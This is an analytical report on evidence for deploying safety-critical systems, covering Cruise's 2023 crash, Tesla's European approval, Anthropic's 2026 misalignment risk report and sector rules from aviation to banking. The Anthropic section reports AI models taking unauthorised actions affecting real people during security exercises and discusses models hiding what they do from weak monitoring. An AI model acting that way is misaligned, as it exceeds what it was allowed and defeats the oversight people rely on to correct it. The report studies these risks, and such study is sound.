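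Two state agencies controlled the service. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued permits to drive, and the Public Utilities Commission decided whether Cruise could charge passengers. In August 2023, the commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo sell rides across San Francisco at any hour, knowing that it had no proof of safety. John Reynolds, who voted in favour, said that the data to judge driverless cars against human drivers did not yet exist, but that he believed in the technology's potential. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

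On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, and she was seriously injured. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

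The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the software. It estimated that, without the correction, a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there was a 90% to 99% chance of no such collision in a million miles, so the September comparison was unlikely to reveal the fault.

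By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in its cities are involved in a serious-injury crash about once every 4 million miles. The fault in Cruise's vehicles would have added serious-injury crashes at 4% to 43% of that rate. A fleet with this fault could still have injured fewer people than human drivers do if its other serious crashes were rare enough.

The collision figures were probably accurate, but they gave little reason for confidence about unusual crashes. A low average collision rate also did not oblige the DMV to accept the software fault once it was known. Cruise could correct the software within weeks, so the relevant comparison was with cars without the fault, not with human drivers.

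Cruise's failure to disclose what had happened was a separate problem. Its staff met city, state and federal officials the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees already knew the car had dragged the woman. Staff tried to play the full video, but connection problems interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. The DMV cited both misrepresentation and unsafe vehicles as grounds for the suspension.

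Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and it paid another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

Incomplete reporting damages uncertified evidence more than one bad crash does. Cruise's staff supplied the mileage, described the collisions and judged which ones carried a meaningful risk of injury. Readers who learn that the company left the worst part out of one crash report have reason to doubt its other figures, even if those were correct.

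### Tesla's supervised driving system in Europe

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and follows a route, but a human driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. It is sold in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that assist a driver. Other EU countries could then recognise the approval themselves or wait for an EU-wide decision.

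Crash figures for a supervised system measure the driver and the system together. An accident requires the system to make a dangerous error and the driver to miss it, so the same crash rate can come from very different systems. Some invented numbers show the difficulty:

| Dangerous errors by the system | Share that the driver misses | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 1,000,000 miles |
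| 1 per 1,000 miles | 1 in 100 | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 50 | 1 per 500,000 miles |

In the first row, the pair has a good record although the system alone would be extremely dangerous. In the last row, the system is ten times better, but the pair crashes twice as often because drivers who rarely see an error pay less attention. Evidence about the pair can support approving a supervised system, but not Elon Musk's repeated statements that the system will soon drive without supervision, which need evidence about the system alone.

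#### The company's figures

In late 2025, Tesla's website reported about 5 million miles between major collisions for drivers using the system in North America, compared with about 700,000 miles for the average American driver. This sevenfold difference does not measure the system's effect, because Tesla owners drive newer cars than average and choose when to switch the system on. A driver who uses it on an easy road and switches it off at a difficult junction improves its record without making anyone safer. A fairer test would compare the same owners on the same kinds of road, with the system available at random times.

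Tesla nevertheless gave its own statistics to regulators, including those in Sweden and the Netherlands (Jha, 2026, *Tesla submitted self-produced FSD safety figures*). According to *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026), Reuters found in May that the published figures were highly exaggerated and reported in June that those sent to regulators were inflated too.

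RDW replied that it had not relied on Tesla's statistics. It said it had done its own "extensive testing" on closed tracks and public roads, but did not explain how it measured performance or safety. If RDW's account is right, the flaws in Tesla's figures do not undermine the Dutch decision.

However, no feasible test programme could have certified a low crash rate. Suppose RDW's drivers had covered a million kilometres without a serious crash. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per million kilometres, about 20 times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. Professional testers probably also catch more errors than ordinary owners, so their record would make the driver and system together look safer than they would be in ordinary use. RDW's tests may have been good evidence of how the system behaves in chosen situations and of how it keeps drivers attentive, but concluding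 from them that it is "safe enough on European roads" would still be a judgement.

#### Secrecy and objections

RDW has not published its reasons. It told Reuters that details of the review were Tesla's commercial secrets. Emails that Reuters obtained show that Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024. European experts in vehicle-safety law told Kirkham and Mannes that RDW was withholding far too much.

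A secret review may still be sound, but outsiders cannot tell whether RDW attempted a statistical comparison, attempted one and found it inconclusive, or relied on an assumption that does not hold. Tesla has a reasonable interest in hiding how its software works, but it is harder to see why the distance driven, how often testers had to intervene, and the pass marks must also be secret.

The secrecy also affects how much weight the other national approvals deserve. Prior (2026) reported in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* that, after Italy joined, 12 of the 27 member states had endorsed the system by late November. If the other 11 mostly trusted the Dutch review, the 12 endorsements are closer to one independent assessment than to 12.

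Sweden's transport authority raised a more specific objection in June, when it urged the EU to reject the software unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). Anyone can check whether the car will exceed a limit, and a regulator can forbid speeding without first using crash statistics to estimate how many people it would injure.

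The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objected to the procedure in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026). It warned that an unelected committee could, behind closed doors, allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on a single national approval.

Two deaths in the United States then added to the pressure. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two 2020 Model 3 cars that stopped in live freeway lanes in Florida and Arizona in October 2025. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla confirmed in its reports to NHTSA that a driver-assistance system was engaged, but it blacked out the descriptions of the crashes, the software versions and whether the cars were within the system's intended operating area.

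Without the number of miles driven and a fair comparison, two crashes are not enough to show that the system is more dangerous than an unassisted driver. The crashes also happened six months before the Dutch approval, and because the software version is hidden, nobody outside Tesla and the regulator can tell how closely that software resembles the European release. Stopping in fast traffic is still a failure worth testing for, because it gives the driver only seconds to react.

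#### The decision in December 2026

Approval across the EU requires the votes of 15 member states that together hold at least 65% of its population. Large countries therefore matter most, and in October Germany's transport minister backed fast approval. Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, reports that Tesla had offered to rename the system, which addressed one complaint from regulators but did not change how the car drives.

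The committee of national representatives discussed the file at two meetings without a vote. San Vicente (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD* that its next meeting moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December. The draft agenda for that date mentions a possible vote for the first time, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*.

Neither a vote nor approval is certain. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, says only that a vote is possible. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission wants safety-related changes before it will grant approval. According to Matta in *Tesla FSD*, Musk still hopes for a favourable decision this month.

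Tesla's statistics were poor evidence for the claim they were meant to support. It is unclear whether RDW also made a mistake, because its evidence is secret and European drivers have used the system for less than eight months. The Commission's demand for changes suggests that the Dutch review left some safety questions unsettled, but it is not evidence that the system has caused more crashes in Europe.

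### Anthropic's risk report

An AI company that wants to rule out a catastrophe cannot measure how often models cause one, because none has yet done so. That record is weak evidence of safety. If the risk were 1% a year, which few people would accept, a year without a catastrophe would still be 99% likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore relies on a structured argument, much like a safety case.

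The report came out on 14 August 2026 and covers the period up to 15 July. Its section on misalignment mainly concerns two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. A misaligned model is, roughly, one whose internal reasoning a well-informed person would consider unethical or contrary to the model's intended values. Such a model could use its access inside a company to do lasting damage, for instance by corrupting safety research.

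Anthropic rated this risk "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the February rating was "very low". Anthropic made the decision itself. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a trust that oversees the company could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not.

#### How the argument works

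The argument divides misalignment into forms that Anthropic already knows about, unknown forms that would appear across many situations, and unknown forms that would appear only in particular ones. For each of these,

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, which is true by definition but useful only if someone can estimate the terms. Anthropic states its confidence in words. For example, it considers unknown, severe and widespread misalignment "very unlikely", and thinks people would be "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe if it did exist.

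Several of these estimates depend on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. An invented example shows how much a shared assumption can matter. Suppose that the probability, the harm (as a fraction of the worst case) and the unprevented share are each 10% if the first claim is true. Their product is 1 in 1,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the claim is false, and that each factor would then be 50%:

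0.95 × 0.1³ + 0.05 × 0.5³ = 0.0072

The risk is about seven times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt. Butler and Finelli's warning about three versions of a flight program applies here, because separate lines of defence give much less protection if they can all fail because of one hidden fact.

The same assumption determines how reassuring it is to find no problem. If a hidden problem has a 10% chance of existing, and a search would find it 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If the search would find it only half the time, the chance falls to about 5%.

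Over the summer, Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 records found three incidents but missed a set of records that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The larger scan is reassuring about visible misbehaviour, but it is weaker evidence about a model that deliberately hides its actions. Mowshowitz asks why Anthropic noticed none of the incidents until events at another company prompted it to look.

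#### METR's review

In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based partly on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

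These conclusions are compatible. A reviewer can think that a risk is probably low and also that the evidence could not have revealed a high one. Similarly, an engineer may expect a bridge to hold because traffic is light, yet doubt the inspection that passed it.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing, and METR says none of its conclusions changed during Anthropic's checks. The review is an informed second opinion that gives no error probability and does not independently measure the risk.

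Anthropic also disclosed several unflattering facts in the report, including that its filters against biological-weapons requests did not run on 133 million contractor chats over eleven months. Mowshowitz was initially sceptical of such reports but changed his mind, partly because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it did not have to. Although the conclusion may still be wrong, this openness allows critics to challenge particular steps, which the Dutch review of Tesla's system does not.

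#### What later evidence added

A serious incident became public ten days before the August report. The UK AI Security Institute had given Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic was still planning its own analysis of those runs in September, so the report could not have taken it into account.

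Nine out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 36%. The interval applies to that exercise under those conditions, and is a poor guide to how often the model would do something similar in ordinary use, where people ask for different things and the safeguards are on. The incident does not refute the report's rating, which concerns only catastrophic harm, but it is evidence against any broader claim that the model reliably stays within the limits of its task.

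The larger problem is that the judgement may not hold for later models. If the risk is low mainly because the models are not capable enough, the argument weakens with every improvement in capability. A team that reused July's conclusion for a stronger model would wrongly treat an old record as evidence about a new system, despite having a specific reason to expect the new system to be more dangerous.

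Capability is also hard to bound. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, but had too few difficult tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Using some further information from Anthropic, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The tests were not designed to measure whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but they do show that even "not yet capable enough" was a judgement made without a certificate.

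In November, METR reviewed a different part of the risk report, about models that speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

METR had much more access this time, but its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and lists the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The study adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer with the same access might have reached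 a different conclusion.

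## What standards and regulators require before deployment

Cruise, Tesla and Anthropic did not have to pass a fixed numerical test. Older safety-critical industries have written rules for deployment decisions, which differ most in what happens when nobody can prove a claim about rare failures.

| Sector | Risk level | Evidence that counts | Who checks | If nobody can prove the tail claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
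| Airliners | One failure per billion flight hours, for each kind of catastrophic failure | Failure analysis for hardware, a strict development process for software | Aviation authority | Change the design, or limit what the software controls |
| Industrial plants | Four bands of failure rates | Analysis, prescribed methods, sometimes past use | An assessor, more independent as the risk rises | Claim less and add separate protection |
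| Automated driving, UN rules | At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | Audited safety management, a safety case, tests | Approval authority or assessor | No approval, or a narrower operating domain |
| Automated driving, US | No specific standard yet | The manufacturer's own certification to general vehicle standards | The manufacturer, then the regulator after release | Investigation and recall |
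| Medical devices, US (main route) | As safe and effective as a device already on sale | Comparison with that device | Food and Drug Administration | More data or a stricter route |
| Bank trading models | Losses exceed a forecast limit on 1% of days | Daily results | The bank and its supervisor | More capital, then loss of the model |
| High-risk AI, EU | "Acceptable" risk, with no number | Tests and documentation | Often the provider itself | Correct, restrict or withdraw the system |

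### Aviation: a number for the aircraft, a process for the software

The aviation target comes from a short calculation in the European certification guidance known as AMC 25.1309. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failed systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that would be catastrophic, and shared the allowance equally among them:

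(1 in 1,000,000) × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

According to the guidance, the figure of 100 is arbitrary. An aircraft with 200 such failures could meet the target for each one and still have twice the intended total risk.

Engineers can calculate whether a hardware design meets the target from the failure rates of its parts and the number of independent backups. They can't do this for software, because two copies of a program contain the same bugs, and no feasible test can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion.

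Aviation therefore regulates how companies write the software. The standard, DO-178C, sorts programs into five levels by the worst consequence of a failure. The top level has 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer must check 30 of them. One objective requires tests showing that every condition in every decision affects the outcome. For the rule "if A and B, extend the flaps", this takes three tests: both true, only A true, and only B true. DO-178C states that meeting a level does not give the software a failure rate, so compliance is evidence of great care in development but does not certify that an airliner's software meets the billion-hour target.

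The record suggests that the care works. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a 2011 paper for the claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because software developed under this standard failed. That claim is narrow because it doesn't cover software that meets dangerous requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, a program did what its requirements specified and repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. A strict process is good at catching code that departs from its requirements but much weaker at catching bad requirements.

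Neural networks fit this process badly. A network's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, but the code that runs it may be a few loops of arithmetic, so a handful of tests can run every line and reveal almost nothing about how the network behaves. Formal proofs are an alternative for small networks, but Levy and Perl put the practical limit of exact methods at a few thousand neurons.

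At the end of 2025, neither the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a finished standard for certifying a neural network whose failure would be catastrophic. EASA published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and made its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA favours starting with less critical uses and separates systems that stop learning before service from those that continue. Until a standard is finished, a developer can add a simple conventional program that takes over when the network leaves safe limits, and certify that program instead.

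### Industrial systems: failure bands and "proven in use"

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers choose the level from a hazard analysis before they design the system. Each level has a band of allowed failure rates, measured in failures per demand for a system that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, and in dangerous failures per hour for one that works continuously. The last column shows the result of applying the rule of three to the highest rate in each hourly band.

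| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours without failure to show it (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 300 million |

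As in aviation, the level chosen for a piece of software mostly determines which development methods the standard recommends. It also determines how independent the assessor should be. An independent person may be enough at SIL 1, while SIL 4 calls for a separate organisation.

The standard also allows a component to qualify as "proven in use" if it meets strict requirements. Its function must be clearly limited. The evidence must concern a specific version, operated under conditions close to those of the new use, and the user must analyse and test any differences. Past operation counts only if people reliably detected and reported failures.

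The reporting condition can change the outcome. Suppose 5,000 identical valve controllers run for a year without a known dangerous failure. That is 43.8 million hours, enough for SIL 3. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours, so if one had gone unreported, the record would actually fall short. Software that changes every month may never build up such a record.

When a plant needs more reliability than anyone can demonstrate for its software, the usual answer is to claim a lower reliability for the software and add a separate protection system. The British nuclear limit on the software claim, for example, is one failure in 10,000 demands. The second system should preferably use a different technology, so that the two are unlikely to share a fault.

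### What the National Academies found about machine learning

Engineers normally begin with a written specification and check the finished component against it. The National Academies point out that a learned component has no written specification, because its training examples serve as the specification. The examples can never include every possible input, so safety depends on the component behaving sensibly on inputs they leave out.

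The National Academies concluded in a 2025 report that machine learning does not yet meet the standards of safety-critical engineering. Its statistical assumptions give little weight to rare events, and nobody can guarantee that a learned component will work equally well in every condition it meets. Formal verification does not yet make up for these shortcomings. They describe the available methods as "orders of magnitude behind" the networks that modern perception systems use.

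Some of the necessary assumptions also can't be checked before deployment. A driverless car needs a detector that flags objects unlike anything in its training data. Engineers can test the detector by leaving, say, wheelchairs and horses out of the training data and checking whether it flags them. The result is a good estimate of how well it will flag other unfamiliar objects only if those objects resemble wheelchairs and horses, which nobody can know in advance.

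The report recommends dividing the operating domain into scenarios, such as a right turn across a crossing in rain, and setting an accuracy target for each. This stops a system from performing badly in rare conditions to gain accuracy in common ones. A separate team should specify and collect its own test data, so that the developers' blind spots do not carry over into the tests.

The plan is sensible but requires a lot of testing. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 in each of 1,000 scenarios takes about 3 million tests without a failure. The plan also depends on a complete list of scenarios, although according to the report, open environments can be expected to produce new situations. The findings are expert judgements rather than experimental results, but the experiments and accident records support their main point, that good average performance is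 weak evidence about rare conditions.

### Road vehicles: the safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this taxi is safe enough to carry passengers in Phoenix without a driver". The developer breaks it into smaller claims, supports each with evidence, and explains why the evidence is sufficient. One smaller claim might be that the car always waits for a stopped school bus. The evidence could be simulations, track tests and road data, with an argument that the simulated buses are realistic and that later software releases will not change the behaviour. In Waymo's case, the argument about later releases failed.

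UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, describes what a safety case should cover, including design decisions, risk assessments and tests. It leaves the acceptable level of risk to the developer. A safety case can therefore include certificates, uncertified improvements and engineering judgement, provided each supports the claim attached to it.

This flexibility makes it easy to write a poor safety case. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that its safety case was full of errors and had left many hazards unresolved. The people preparing it had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. This assumption made them less careful, and they wrote the argument to support it. A reviewer who looks for reasons the claim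 might be false can provide some protection against this.

#### The UN rules

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, write a safety case, use credible test methods, and monitor their vehicles after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules rely on these requirements more than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

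The rules exist as a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and as a template that countries such as the United States and China can turn into national rules. Countries in the first group recognise each other's approvals, so, as with the Dutch approval of Tesla's system, one authority's mistake could affect many countries. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

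An automated vehicle must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. This is stricter than Waymo's benchmark of average drivers, but it is hard to turn into a crash rate without mileage data for careful drivers. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to apply the comparison, with no approach presumed better, as long as they explain their choice.

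The choice of reference driver can decide whether an automated car passes. At 50 kilometres per hour, with hard braking, a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops in about 24 metres, while one who takes 1.5 seconds needs about 35 metres. An automated car that needs 30 metres beats only the slower driver, but a manufacturer could try to defend either driver as competent and careful. How strict the standard is therefore depends heavily on how firmly authorities question the choice of driver.

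As adopted, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggested an indicative limit for fully automated vehicles of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but allowed manufacturers to use other measures. By the rule of three, showing directly that a vehicle meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times the distance in Waymo's comparison. A manufacturer can use the limit as a design target but cannot certify by driving before release that a vehicle meets it.

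#### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that federal standards mainly assume a human driver. In March 2026, NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that federal law requires such standards to be practicable and objective. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements", according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He hopes to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends.

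This approach fits awkwardly with the UN rules, although the United States voted for them. NHTSA plans to test "behavioral competencies", such as stopping for a school bus. Competent reviewers should find it easier to agree on whether a car passed such a test than on whether a safety case is sound. If a car passed 300 staged school-bus stops without a failure, its failure rate in those conditions would be below 1%, at 95% confidence. Such a test might well have caught Waymo's fault. It would not cover hazards that nobody had thought to stage, whereas a safety case at least requires a systematic search for them.

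In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew another proposal, for a voluntary programme called AV STEP. Companies would have accepted independent assessment and more reporting in return for possible exemptions from vehicle standards. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers objected to the burden and that NHTSA expected few to join. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, had wanted the programme to be mandatory.

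The rest of the system relies heavily on oversight after release. Companies must report certain crashes, and NHTSA's follow-up of these reports contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. For exempted vehicles, such as those without a steering wheel, NHTSA can now limit them at first to a small operating area and low speeds, then loosen the terms later or tighten them if a problem appears.

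### Medicine: equivalent to what came before

Most medical AI in the United States reaches the market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the old one and must not raise different questions of safety. The highest-risk devices need a stricter approval based on their own evidence.

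Equivalence only compares a new device with an older one, so any weakness in the older device can carry over. Small differences can also add up over a series of comparisons, as they can in a chain of non-inferiority trials. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the predecessors of a metal hip implant that its maker recalled in 2010 because it failed too often. The implant had reached the market through a chain of 95 earlier devices going back more than five decades. Each step may have looked small, but nobody had tested the final design in a clinical trial before it was sold.

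Medical software changes more often than devices such as hip implants. Since 2022, American law has let medical device manufacturers submit a plan for future changes along with the original product. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts it, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan might, for example, allow retraining on images from new scanners if the updated software still finds at least 90% of tumours in a fixed set of cases not used in training.

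A plan like this sets the pass mark before anyone has results to defend. The 90% in the example is also an absolute limit, so a series of slightly worse versions cannot drift below it unnoticed. But reusing the same test cases for every update would gradually favour versions that happen to do well on those cases.

Neither route normally requires proof about very rare failures. If a test on 300 patients finds no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, and the FDA relies on reports from hospitals and manufacturers to find rarer problems. These reports can reveal a new kind of failure, but they are a poor measure of how often it happens, because many incidents go unreported.

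### Banking: use the estimate, then punish the errors

Banks use tail estimates every day without certificates. Under the Basel Committee's international standard, a bank with an approved model estimates its average trading loss over the worst 2.5% of outcomes in a period of market stress. This is CVaR with α = 2.5%, which bankers call expected shortfall. The estimate determines how much capital the bank must hold against losses.

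Supervisors check a simpler forecast from the same model, a daily loss limit that the bank is expected to exceed on only 1% of days. The bank counts the days when its loss exceeds the limit, called exceptions, over about 250 trading days, and the total sets a multiplier for its capital. The last two columns give the chance of each result if days are independent.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 2% |
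|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | green | 1.50 | 89% | 44% |
| 5 | amber | 1.70 | 6.7% | 18% |
| 6 | amber | 1.76 | 2.7% | 15% |
| 7 | amber | 1.83 | 1.0% | 11% |
| 8 | amber | 1.88 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 9 | amber | 1.92 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 10 or more | red | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

If the bank's average tail estimate is $100 million, its basic requirement is about $150 million in the green zone and $200 million in the red zone. A single trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must switch from its own model to a standard formula, which usually requires more capital. Countries adopt the Basel standard at different times, and some still apply an older table with multipliers from 3 to 4, where the penalty is also at most a third more capital.

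The test is weak, since a model whose limit fails twice as often as it should still has a 44% chance of a green result. The penalties rise in steps because a few extra exceptions could easily be bad luck, while ten almost certainly are not. The test also counts a loss $1 above the limit and a loss of ten times the limit as one exception each, so it provides little information about the average loss beyond the limit, which determines the capital.

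The arrangement still works better in banking than it would in aviation. Banks get a new result every trading day, so losses in the 1% tail occur about two or three times a year. Capital can also absorb a loss after the model has failed, whereas making an airline hold more money after a crash would not undo the deaths. Checking an estimate in service is therefore a reasonable substitute for a certificate when failures are frequent, moderate and reversible.

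### General AI laws and the missing number

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level but does not specify that level. Levy and Perl find the same gap in the US government's voluntary risk-management framework and in a Council of Europe treaty. They argue that without a number, companies document their procedures instead of showing how often their systems fail. This criticism is fair for general laws, but sector rules sometimes give figures, as the EU's driving regulation did.

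Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it covers. The developer would then use two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the system's failure probability stays below that limit. RoMA takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and creates many slightly altered versions with added glare or noise. For each version, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It fits a bell curve to these scores, after transforming them if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate the chance that a score exceeds a danger threshold. gRoMA averages the results over many photographs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error.

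Their example is an emergency-braking system with a limit of one failure per billion hours. They report no measurements for it and do not calculate the number of photographs required. With Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence requires

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

A computer that checked a million photographs a second would need about 73,000 years. A direct test that counts failures and finds none needs only 4.6 billion cases, so the choice of inequality accounts for most of that time. But a developer could not come close to collecting even 4.6 billion independent, realistic photographs of pedestrians.

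The bell curve does not solve the problem, because a probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the average and a sample of 1,000 altered images rarely reaches beyond three or four. The standard checks for normality cannot test the assumed shape of the curve between those points. In one comparison with exact counts for a language model, RoMA's estimate was 94.44% and the true value was 94.61%. That is very accurate for a common event, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times the limit in the braking example.

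The limit is also set per hour, while the tools estimate a probability per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, and one misread image seldom causes a crash. Converting one figure into the other requires a model of the whole car, which Levy and Perl do not provide. They do acknowledge that the bell-curve assumption can fail, that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the certificate does not cover conditions outside the agreed range.

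The first stage of the proposal is more useful than the second. If the limit is public, people can object to it before deployment, and the developer can't choose the standard after seeing the results. Ordinary statistics are enough to check moderate limits. For example, 4,600 fresh cases without a failure support a failure rate below one in 1,000 at 99% confidence.

A numerical limit that nobody can check may also give a false impression of precision, and companies may meet it by defining "failure" narrowly. Levy and Perl compare their limit to a speed limit, through which society accepts some deaths in exchange for mobility. But a police officer can measure a car's speed, and drivers don't have to prove how likely they are to kill someone. For very rare harms, lawmakers may do better to require specific behaviour that an inspector can test, alongside a published target for the overall risk.

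### What the sectors share

The stronger regimes share four features: a bounded claim about a stated use, a check of that claim by someone other than the developer, monitoring by the operator for failures in service, and rules for what happens when a failure occurs. None of these requires a certificate for the rarest failures, and no sector in the table obtains one by testing alone.

The newer AI rules often lack at least one of these parts. US rules for driverless cars provide for monitoring and recalls but require no independent check before release, and the EU AI Act sets no numerical bound. Rules also differ in how much of the response to failure they leave to judgement. A bank knows in advance what its multiplier will be if it has five exceptions, whereas Waymo and NHTSA had to work out what to do about the school buses while the cars were still on the road. Most regulators could easily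 follow the banking example by agreeing with the developer before release which events will trigger a restriction and who has the authority to impose it.

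## Which decisions uncertified evidence can support

A regulator who refuses a system until someone proves it safe leaves people with whatever it would have replaced. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, nearly all in crashes involving human drivers. If driverless cars would have killed fewer, each year of waiting for proof led to avoidable deaths. Whether this justifies early release depends on how sure anyone can be that the new system is better, and on what happens if it is worse.

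### The case for early release

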